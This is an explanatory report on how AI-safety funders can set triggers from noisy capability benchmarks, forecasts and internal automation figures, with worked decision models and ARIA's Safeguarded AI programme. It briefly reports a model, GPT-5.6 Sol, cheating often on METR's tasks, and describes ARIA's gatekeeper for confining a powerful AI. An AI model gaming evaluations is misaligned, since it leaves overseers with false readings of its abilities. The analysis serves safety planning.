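METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from only a few attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

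For the funder, a reading of 100 hours could then mean anything from 43 to 230. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to almost five months, which is a lot when her response takes twelve. The trend is safer to rely on than the level, but the doubling time could also be distorted if METR's harder tasks happened to go to stronger professionals, because the times recorded for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether this had happened.

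Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. METR's curve assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely rises with length between about two and 30 minutes. Getting from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours. Lee's figures put GPT-4 at four minutes in March 2023 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at 40 minutes in December 2024, so some of the rapid growth in that period may reflect how little difficulty rises over this range. Elsewhere the relationship is close to METR's assumption, so this is less of a concern for more recent growth, though nobody has shown that the assumption holds at 800 hours.

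METR sometimes changes the test too. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured. The estimates changed, though most stayed within the old intervals. In March, METR corrected a further mistake in its analysis. The funder's plan should name the version of the test and state whether a later correction can undo a trigger that has already fired.

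Even a perfect measurement of these tasks would not show whether they resemble the work she is worried about. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that software marks all the tasks automatically, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalise mistakes. He also thinks the group of people whose times METR used was too small and unrepresentative. METR accepts much of the criticism about realism, and reports that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. In one example from the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

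A long run of steady doublings in time horizons is evidence that AI abilities are growing quickly, even though a horizon of 100 hours doesn't mean that AI can do 100 hours of anyone's job. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons themselves differed widely between them. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

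### Choosing between early and certain

If the funder had responded to METR's warning by lowering her trigger to 16 hours, the top of the reliable range, her deadline of 800 hours would have been about 5.6 doublings past the trigger instead of three. The notice each trigger gives depends on the doubling time. METR estimated this at about seven months in its original 2025 paper and, in January 2026, at 89 days for the period since 2024.

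| If the horizon doubles every | Notice from a 16-hour trigger | Notice from a 100-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 23 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 40 months | 21 months |

The lower trigger always leaves her the year she needs, but it might start the policy work more than two years too soon, using money that could have funded doctoral students. The higher trigger wastes less but comes too late if progress is fast. The earlier a trigger comes, the less certain the amount of notice is. The best and worst cases differ by 23 months for the lower trigger and 12 for the higher one. She could reduce the conflict by shortening her lead time, for instance by having the policy work drafted in advance. A faster response would let her wait for a later and more informative reading.

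### Benchmarks that fill up

Errors in a benchmark can prevent a capability trigger from firing. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The scores come from slightly different tests, because the launch set had 50 problems and Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43, following a review that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. This hardly affects the conclusion that AI became much better at mathematics, but it matters for a trigger with a precise threshold. If just one in ten of the original problems had a wrong answer key, a model that solved everything correctly would have scored 90%, and a trigger set at 95% could never have fired.

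The larger weakness is that a near-perfect score on research mathematics doesn't show that AI can do research. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed only 35% of attempts to launch training runs this year without human help, and 25% of the coding work on the systems that run its models. Mathematics problems with definite answers suit the way developers train models because software can check each attempt, but much less of the work in running a research project can be checked this way.

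ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments that people can solve. The best score was about 0.5% at its release in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% at the beginning of September. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes information to a model and handles its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats all models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that had features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working memory.

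A trigger of 80% would have fired under one harness but not the other. Which score is right depends on what the trigger is for. Following a trend requires comparing like with like, so 62.7% is the right score for that purpose, but a trigger for a dangerous capability should use the highest score that a skilled user could obtain. Karnofsky applies this principle to evaluations generally, since a threat actor would not be limited to the standard harness.

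The exact threshold also mattered less than it would have seemed to in March, because the best score roughly doubled in six weeks. A committee that had spent months choosing between 35% and 60% would have gained very little.

### An average of many benchmarks

Epoch's Capabilities Index addresses saturation by combining many benchmarks on one scale. When models score near the top of one test, harder tests can still separate them. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The scale is also fairly stable. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition of Epoch's figures and 142.7 in a later one. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, that difference equals about ten days of progress. A developer would also find it harder to inflate a broad average than a single score.

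But nobody can tell from an index score of 167 what a model can do. The funder could explain why 800 hours of work would worry her, but she would have to extrapolate a line to arrive at a threshold of 180 index points. Averaging benchmarks also can't remove a flaw they share. METR makes this point about Anthropic's version of the index, which may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. An index of public models also lags by however long companies keep their best models private.

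In November, OpenAI proposed tracking perplexity, a more basic measure than benchmark scores. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of its training. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that the company published how its models' perplexity had improved over time and called on others to do the same, so that the industry could use the figure to pace itself. Perplexity has no pass mark to saturate, but it is even harder to translate into abilities than an index score, and only the developer can supply it.

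### Measurements of real work

The most relevant indicators describe what AI does inside the companies that build it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If the funder fears that AI will soon automate AI research, this is close to what she wants to measure. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the rater was similar to the system being rated, and a change in the rater could look like a change in the research. The result also depends on what counts as leading. METR's interviews at the company suggested that AI contributed mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far.

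OpenAI estimates that the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks its agents complete without help rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. A funder could set a trigger of 50%, but success varies widely by type of work, so the overall rate depends on the mix of tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs and 25% of the coding work. If each made up half of the tasks, the overall rate would be 52%. If researchers then increased monitoring to three quarters of the tasks, the rate would rise to about 66% with no improvement in ability. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that people often had to correct apparently finished work substantially.

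Asking staff is easier but much less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that it made the company as a whole about twice as fast. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't translate into the same gain for a company. Controlled experiments would be better, but they are becoming difficult. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task.

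Painter (2025) expected some of this in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*. METR had spent months devising research tasks that would fill a working day, and he thought models might soon saturate even those. He suggested basing some triggers on how much people use AI, or on incident reports. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up 62% in a month. Spending cannot saturate, but it doesn't measure how much people get from the tools. Incident reports are more concrete, but for many purposes they come too late, since the first one may describe the harm the plan was meant to prevent.

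### The indicators compared

The verdicts below are for a group like the funder, whose plan depends on how soon AI can automate most skilled work, beginning with AI research. A group worried about biological weapons would judge relevance differently.

| Indicator | Tracks the plan | Clear reading | Early enough | Room at the top | Hard to game | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Partly: tidy software tasks | Weak: depends on how METR counts cheating | Yes, with a low threshold | Better since November, when METR added longer tasks | No: GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often | Mostly: a nonprofit that needs developers' cooperation |
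| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Weakly: mathematics only | Good since Epoch corrected the problems | No longer: models have passed it | None | Partly: developers can train hard on mathematics | Mostly: an outside group maintains it |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Weakly: unfamiliar environments | Good if the trigger names the harness | Barely: 0.5% to 62.7% in six months | Little | Partly: a tailored harness raises the score | Yes: the foundation verifies scores |
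| Epoch's index | Partly: broad, but in units with no plain meaning | Good: small revisions | Yes, though it misses unreleased models | Good: Epoch can add harder tests | Fairly: a developer must raise many scores | Mostly: an outside group compiles it |
| Anthropic's automation index | Closely | Weak: depends on the meaning of "leads" | Uncertain: 1% to 26% in six months | Good | No: the company's own models do the rating | No |
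| OpenAI's task success rates | Closely | Weak: depends on the mix of tasks | Yes | Some | No: the company chooses and judges the tasks | No |

In the table, the more relevant measures tend to be less independent. The funder could pair METR's horizon or Epoch's index with one of the companies' own figures, and trust a change more when both show it. The two are not wholly separate, since developers can influence both, but an error in counting cheating would not also change the mix of tasks at OpenAI.

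METR tried to obtain both properties in a single measurement with its investigation at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks there, with access to internal test scores, training data and researchers. In exchange, Anthropic could redact whatever was not already public. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right about the second point, full openness would speed up what METR was measuring.

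## How much noisy evidence should it take to switch?

A safety group that changes its plan after every striking result will waste money on changes it later reverses, but if it waits until nobody could doubt the result, it may act too late to help. The amount of evidence it should require depends mostly on how much switching costs, how valuable each plan is, and what the group believed beforehand.

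### The switching band

Suppose a group can follow plan A, which trains researchers, or plan B, which prepares emergency rules for governments. Timelines are short if very capable AI arrives within six years and long if it arrives later. The table shows how much good each plan would do, in invented points.

| | Timelines are short | Timelines are long |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 | 10 |
| Plan B | 10 | 6 |

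If the probability of short timelines is p, plan A is worth 2p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 8p, and plan B is worth 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p. Plan B is worth 12p − 4 more than plan A, so it is better when p is above 1/3. At that threshold, long timelines are still twice as likely as short ones, but choosing the wrong plan loses eight points if timelines are short and only four if they are long.

Now suppose that changing plans loses a group one point, because staff leave and half-finished projects go to waste. A group on plan A should switch only if plan B leads by more than one point, which happens when p is above 5/12, or about 42%. A group on plan B should switch back only if plan A leads by more than one point, which happens when p is below 1/4. A group should keep its current plan when p is in the switching band between 25% and 42%, so two groups that both put p at 35% can be right to follow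 different plans.

The band widens as switching loses more points. If a switch loses three points, the band runs from 1/12 to 7/12. If it loses four or more, a group that has moved to plan B should never return, even if the group becomes certain that timelines are long.

### What one result is worth

Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence needed to cross the band. The group multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under short timelines divided by its probability under long ones. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and 5/12 means odds of 5 to 7, or about 0.71. To move from 20% to 5/12, the group needs a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. A colleague who started at 5% would need a ratio of almost 14, so the colleague and the group could accept the same payoffs, see the same result and still disagree about switching.

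METR's time horizon shows how hard it can be to get a ratio of 2.9. Suppose the horizon doubles every three months if timelines are short and every seven months if they are long, which is roughly the range of METR's estimates. That is four doublings a year or 1.7. Suppose also that measured growth varies around true growth with a standard deviation of one doubling.

| Measured growth in a year | Likelihood ratio | p, starting from 20% |
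|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.4 | 26% |
| 10 times | 2.9 | 42% |
| 16 times | 13.6 | 77% |

Eightfold growth in a year falls about midway between the two predictions, so it hardly distinguishes them, even though it sounds dramatic. If the group does this calculation before the result comes out, it will be less tempted to fit the answer to the plan it prefers.

The calculation also assumes that the horizon grows quickly only if timelines are short. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with research inside AI companies counts against this assumption. If benchmark results can improve quickly while real work lags, fast horizon growth will also be common when timelines are long, and the likelihood ratio will be closer to one.

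A group that switches when the probability of short timelines is exactly 5/12 should expect timelines to turn out long in seven of twelve such cases. Switching was still the right choice in those seven, even though critics will call them false alarms, because plan A would have lost so much in the other five.

### Waiting for the next result

The band so far is calculated as if each decision were the last, but more evidence is usually on its way. Suppose a group on plan A puts p at 45%, just above the band, and a major evaluation is due in three months. The evaluation has an 80% chance of showing fast progress if timelines are short, and an 80% chance of showing slow progress if they are long.

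Switching now and going back if the result is slow is worth 7.3 points on average to the group. Waiting and switching only after a fast result is worth 8.4 points, not counting any harm from the delay. Waiting scores higher because the result has a 53% chance of being slow, and in that case the group avoids losing points by switching and then switching back.

But plan B may do less good if it starts three months late. The table shows how high p must be before the group should switch immediately, depending on how good the coming evaluation is and how much plan B would still be worth under short timelines.

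| Chance that the result points the right way | Plan B's value after the delay, if timelines are short | Switch now if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 65% |
| 80% | 7 | 44% |
| 60% | 9 | 47% |
| 60% | 7 | 42% |

In the last row the threshold is back at 5/12, so the evaluation isn't worth waiting for. Waiting for more data is good advice only when someone can say which data are coming, how informative they will be, and what will be lost by waiting.

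Economists have studied the same problem in firms. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that pays once to enter a market and again to leave it, while the price of its product varies at random. On a simple calculation, the firm should enter when the price covers its running costs plus the interest on the entry cost. Dixit's firm waits for a higher price, since the price might fall again after it has paid. Once in the market, it also stays at some prices where it should leave on the simple calculation. Dixit calls this hysteresis, and found it significant even when the costs of entering and leaving were small. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) uses it to explain why real firms absorb losses for long periods.

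A group that wants to keep its present plan could cite this theory, but it has limits. Dixit's firm can enter next year on the same terms as today, whereas plan B may be useless by then. Research projects can also behave differently from factories. *"Reverse Hysteresis"* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm whose research has unpredictable results. Like Dixit's firm, it waits longer to invest than the simple calculation suggests, but it sometimes gives up sooner than that calculation suggests, while it could still expect a profit. So economics gives a group less reason to cling to a research programme than to hesitate before starting one.

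Waiting a year may not make the future clearer, either. When a reader asked whether data from 2026 should narrow the forecast for automated coding, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average. But if progress turned out slower than expected, the forecasters might become less certain, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

### Watching a run of results

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. After each result, the observer multiplies together all the likelihood ratios so far and stops when the product passes an upper or lower limit, which depends on the acceptable error rates. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect, the upper limit is 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16 and the lower is 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21.

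If timelines are short and each result has an 80% chance of pointing the right way, the test needs about three results on average to reach a conclusion. If the chance is only 60%, it needs about 25. At one result per quarter, collecting 25 would take about six years, and very capable AI would have arrived by then.

The upper limit of 16 is also far stricter than the 2.9 the group needs. Starting from 20%, the group would not switch until p reached 80%, when plan B would already lead by 5.6 points. Scientists adopted low false-alarm rates to keep errors out of the literature, but a group with a deadline should base its limits on its own payoffs.

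Wald's test assumes that one hypothesis was true all along. AI progress might instead speed up partway through, and a long record of ordinary results would then hide the change. Engineers detect such changes with CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. In a simple version, the group adds a point for each month AI progress beats its forecast and subtracts one for each month it doesn't. The total never goes below zero, so a long run of ordinary months can't build up a deficit that hides a later speedup. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a set level.

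Suppose progress beats the forecast in 40% of months at the old pace and in 60% after a real acceleration.

| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm at the old pace | Average time to detect a real acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9 months | 4 months |
| 4 points | 41 months | 12 months |
| 6 points | 126 months | 21 months |

A group that needs a year to respond would probably find 21 months too slow. A two-point threshold would give it a false alarm most years, so the group should tie only a low-effort response to that threshold, such as a review meeting.

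### Why three new models are not three pieces of evidence

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each result adds information that the earlier ones didn't already imply. Results from successive AI models often add little, because a company reuses much of the data and many of the methods behind its last model, its rivals adopt the same ideas, and evaluators test all the models on the same tasks. If those tasks suit current models unusually well, every score will be too high.

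Suppose three new models produce results that are each twice as likely under short timelines. A group that treats the results as independent multiplies its odds by eight, and p rises from 20% to 67%. But if the same advance in training produced all three results, the correct factor is about two, and p rises only to 33%, inside the switching band. The group can estimate where p should fall between these figures by asking how much the second result would have surprised someone who already knew the first. Looking for a trend across several models, as the UK research agency ARIA does, protects against a fluke in one of them, but not against a flaw in a test used on all of them.

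Groups can also double-count evidence by relying on forecasters who read the same report. After METR's assessment of Anthropic came out this autumn, Mowshowitz described two prominent reactions, a revised forecast from the AI Futures Project and new predictions from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A group that updated on the assessment and then again on each reaction would count much of METR's evidence three times. Mowshowitz also complained that many people were only now catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If so, some of this autumn's changes in forecasts reflect older evidence.

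### How much real forecasts move

On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,800 people have predicted when a "weakly general" AI system will exist. The question has been open since January 2020, and the median answer has moved both earlier and later over the past 14 months.

| Date of the forecast | Median date for weakly general AI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
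| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months |

A group that followed plan B whenever the median was less than two years away, and plan A otherwise, would have been on plan B in August 2025, on plan A by July 2026, and on plan B again by October. If it had instead moved to plan B below 18 months and back to plan A only above 30 months, it would have stayed on plan A until this October and changed plans once.

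The range of opinion was much wider than these movements. In August 2025, the middle half of the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) ran from January 2026 to June 2030. The Decoder had reported an older Metaculus median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the site's forecast in early 2020. That date has passed with the question still open.

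The wording of the question probably accounts for some of the noise. The original text of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires a single system to pass four tests. It must hold a conversation well enough to win a particular Turing test prize, and score at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to. It must match the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SATs. And it must learn to explore every room of the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Developers have little commercial reason to train a model on fewer than ten SATs, so the forecast date could move later even while AI improves quickly.

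This may have happened between October 2025 and July 2026. Over that period, Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved ten months later, while its date for a more demanding question about general AI moved eight months earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032. The second date has since moved to November 2030. A group that read only the first question in July would have concluded that progress was slowing.

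The AI Futures Project has mainly forecast a different milestone, the automated coder, which is the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements from METR account for part of the change. But Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. With the horizon doubling every four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

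In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made only small changes to its forecasts. It judged that reality was moving 70% to 90% as fast as AI 2027, the detailed scenario of rapid progress that its members published in 2025. METR then found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if the company could replace those researchers with the best in the world. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had previously given even odds of it happening before 2029. Mowshowitz puts the chance of it happening in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some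 people are overreacting.

The AI Futures forecasts are also hard to compare with those on Metaculus because, since August, they have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A government-ordered pause would push back the Metaculus date but should not change the AI Futures date.

Small uncertainties in the inputs produce large differences in the dates. The August update included a simple model based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers now work at 2 times their unaided speed, and that the automated coder corresponds to 20 times. He assumed that the gain over unaided speed, now 1, would double every five months. Reaching 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. He treated 1.04 times, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound on the present speed, while Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 times in an April survey. Correcting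 the staff surveys for an unusually strong AI model suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

| Present speed of engineers using AI | Automated coder if the gain doubles every 3.5 months | Automated coder if the gain doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | March 2029 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 times | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 times | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The dates span three years, and nobody has to change their mind about how AI works to get from one end to the other.

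The AI Futures team was somewhat reassured that three methods, based on time horizons, engineers' speed and company revenue, gave similar dates. The agreement deserves some weight, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They admit that they might have been biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

Forecasts also change without new evidence about the world. Brendan Halstead, another author, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 felt too confident and cut it to 60%. A commenter on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues gave an opinion, then lengthened the estimate after looking at the numbers again and conceded that these views weren't very stable. The switching band in the example is about 17 percentage points wide, so one 10-point adjustment like Halstead's could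 cover more than half of it.

In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours compared timeline forecasts from five kinds of expert. All had shortened their estimates in recent years, and none seemed especially reliable. A group would therefore do better to average several sources and respond to lasting changes than to follow any one forecaster's median.

### The same probability can justify different plans

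The points in the two-plan example depend on an unstated judgement about leverage, meaning how much good a group can do if a given timeline turns out to be true. For work against an AI takeover, Forethought splits leverage into how much the group reduces the chance of takeover and how valuable the future it saves is. A group might reduce the risk more if AI comes soon but save a less valuable future, because a rushed transition makes other disasters more likely.

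Two Forethought researchers tried to estimate the second part. Each multiplied the chances of avoiding several ways the future could go badly even without a takeover. One was a seizure of power that leaves fewer than 20 people in control of almost all the world's resources. Others included wars, pandemics and leaders with bad values.

| If AI research is fully automated by the end of | First estimate of the future's value | Second estimate |
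|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

They rated the 2027 world below the 2035 world mainly because power is more likely to become concentrated in the 2027 world. They rated the 2045 world lower still, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence in it. On these figures, a future saved in the 2035 world is worth 1.29 or 1.54 times as much as one saved in the 2027 world.

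If the points in the two-plan example measure only the reduction in risk, the group should divide its short-timeline points by one of those ratios. Plan B then becomes better when the probability of short timelines reaches 39% or 44%, depending on the ratio, rather than 33%. But a researcher who can start immediately might reduce the risk under short timelines by twice as much as the example assumes. That researcher should prefer plan B once the probability reaches 28%, even with the larger ratio.

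There is a good case for giving short timelines more weight than Forethought's figures suggest. Besides the shortage of people working on the problem, the chance of takeover is probably higher if timelines are short, and today's researchers understand current AI systems and companies better than they could those of 2045.

Which timelines to focus on also depends on the overall level of risk. Someone who thinks takeover is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from AI arriving unusually early, and so concentrate on that case. Someone who thinks takeover is almost certain under short timelines may see little hope of changing that outcome and work on longer timelines instead.

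The two researchers' estimates of the value of the 2027 future differ almost fivefold, although their ratios are similar. They also say they might have ranked the short timeline first if they had made the estimates on a different day. A group should therefore check whether it would make the same decision using either ratio, and treat the decision as too close to call if it wouldn't.

Some groups want to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover, such as by making coups harder. Their work matters only if humanity avoids takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely with more time to prepare. Forethought tentatively advises these groups to concentrate on timelines of more than ten years, so they should require more evidence before moving to plan B.

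### What the spending models recommend

Formal models of when to spend money on AI safety treat the decision as choosing a rate of spending rather than choosing between two plans. Money spent now helps even if AI comes soon, while invested money grows and pays for more work later.

A two-year version shows which inputs matter. A fund spends part of its money now and invests the rest at 5% for a year, but AI might arrive before the second round of spending can help. Returns diminish steeply if the good done grows with the square root of the amount spent, and mildly if it grows with that amount raised to the power 0.8.

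| Chance that AI arrives first | Best share to spend now, steeply diminishing returns | Best share to spend now, mildly diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 58% |
| 50% | 79% | 96% |

By comparison, raising the investment return from 5% to 20% lowers the first figure only from 54% to 51%. The chance that AI comes early matters much more, especially when extra money does almost as much good as the first grants.

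Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool for calculating the best spending schedule over many years. They tentatively concluded that funders as a whole should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on risks from AI, and in some cases up to 35%. They attributed this wide range to different views of timelines and other inputs. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3%. In the model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, by contrast, the best rate never exceeded 5%, even with an aggressive timeline.

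One of those inputs, the discount rate, has little to do with AI. In Cook and Corlouer's model, it stands for the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, and one commenter thought 2% was far too high. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* recounts that earlier models often favoured a "patient philanthropist", who invests now to give more later, because those models used a low discount rate. The same commenter noticed that in all of the paper's results, the heaviest spending begins after the single most likely year for AI to arrive, and asked whether this refuted the model.

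A funder may have good reason to hold most of its money past the year AI is most likely to arrive, since even that year may have only a small chance of being the right one, and a fast-growing field can do more if it waits. But if AI did arrive that year, most of the money would be left over.

Cook and Corlouer also found that in most cases the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending each year's interest, so a funder doesn't need a precise timeline to avoid most of the loss. Their figures date from October 2022, though, and a funder who now expects AI much sooner should rerun the model.

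In both models, money buys safety work at a steady rate. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) distinguishes kinds of work by when they are most useful. Work on the details of a particular danger is better done close to it, because it is hard to see far ahead. Choosing a direction for the field, training people, helping the field grow and doing research whose steps must happen in sequence are more useful early. Even if the overall spending rate is right, the money could go to the wrong kinds of work first.

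### A full switch or a gradual one

In the two-plan example, each plan does the same good per dollar at any level of funding, so the group should put everything into the better plan. A small change in p can then move the whole budget from one plan to the other. With diminishing returns, the best split shifts gradually as p changes. The table applies the square-root rule from the funder's example to the two plans.

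| Probability of short timelines | Best share of the budget for plan B |
|---|---|
| 20% | 40% |
| 42% | 57% |
| 80% | 87% |

When p rises from 20% to 42%, the group should move 17% of its budget rather than all of it. If it left the old 40% in place, it would lose only about 1.5% of the good it could do, compared with 13% for a group with everything in plan A. A group with a divided budget can therefore wait through several model releases before reacting. It can't wait indefinitely, because by the time p reaches 80%, it would also lose 13% by keeping the old division.

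How often and how much to change also depends on what makes switching difficult. If every budget change needs a new strategy and a board decision, the group should change rarely and by larger amounts. If the difficulty depends on how much money moves, smaller steps make sense. A funder can often take them by directing new grants to plan B while the old ones run out, which avoids cutting off anyone halfway through a doctorate.

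Some choices can't be divided. A research group of four may achieve nothing with only two people, and a graduate deciding between a doctorate and a government job has to pick one. The full-switch figures, including the loss from switching back, apply to these choices.

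## How long does it take for a capability jump to change a group's work?

A group can use the switching band to judge when the evidence is strong enough to change plans. By then the evidence is some months old, and the new plan will take months more to do any good. The delay has six stages: measuring what a new model can do, publishing the result, recognising that it bears on the group's plan, deciding what to change, carrying out the decision (for instance by hiring people or awarding grants), and waiting for the new work to take effect. The year that the funder allowed for her policy work covered only the last two stages.

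Most groups can't control how long measuring and publishing take, and the time varies with the kind of evidence. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in March 2026 and added it to its time horizon chart on 8 May, between five and ten weeks later. Researchers ran a randomised trial in mid-2025 on whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, and the results appeared in February 2026. If the time horizon was doubling every four months, it roughly tripled between the trial and the results. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field, and it published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of about 40 minutes when the researchers answered, and the best models had passed 16 hours by the time the survey was published.

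Evidence that arrives slowly can still be the most relevant, as the biology trial is for a group worried about biological weapons. But such a group should treat the trial as a finding about the models of mid-2025 and ask what has changed since.

The later stages are easiest to follow at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. In 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award because AI had progressed faster than it expected, and its staff have been unusually open about how that happened.

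### What ARIA set out to build

The award was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and ends in 2027. It originally aimed to let people use powerful AI where mistakes are dangerous, such as running a power grid, without having to trust it. Human experts, with help from ordinary AI models, would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must never happen to it. A more powerful AI, confined to a secure environment, would design a controller and prove that it met the specification. Other software would check the proof. If the check failed, a more cautious backup controller would take over. ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

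ARIA divided the programme into tools for writing the models and specifications, machine learning, and applications in fields such as energy and clinical trials. For the machine learning, it planned to pay one organisation to train an existing frontier model further at four tasks: building mathematical models of the world, reasoning from them consistently, verifying that a plan is safe, and training the controllers.

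In August 2024, ARIA invited early expressions of interest in its *Request for EOI TA2* (2024) and revised its plan in *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) to admit methods with weaker mathematical guarantees. So the machine-learning plan was open to change from the start, at least on technical grounds.

Funding began on 2 April 2025 with a call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025). It offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. One UK non-profit would then receive £18 million for work in 2026 and 2027, though ARIA warned that it might fund nobody if it wasn't confident enough in any of the teams. The June call for the main award, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), asked for 30 to 50 pages by 1 October and evidence that other funders would add at least £3.6 million.

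ARIA also told applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did each of the four tasks, and to predict how the results would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI as well as their own work. This was the right question to ask about the award, because £18 million would buy very little if ordinary models were going to learn the four tasks anyway. But ARIA could have been tracking the same comparison itself since April, rather than asking applicants, who had until October to answer.

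### A year of surprises and a short conversation

By late November the programme's director, David Dalrymple, was explaining why there would be no award. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable at release than he expected. METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He said he was responding to a trend across four or five models rather than to any single one. He didn't give his expected figures, so an outsider can't tell how large the surprises were or when a written trigger would have fired.

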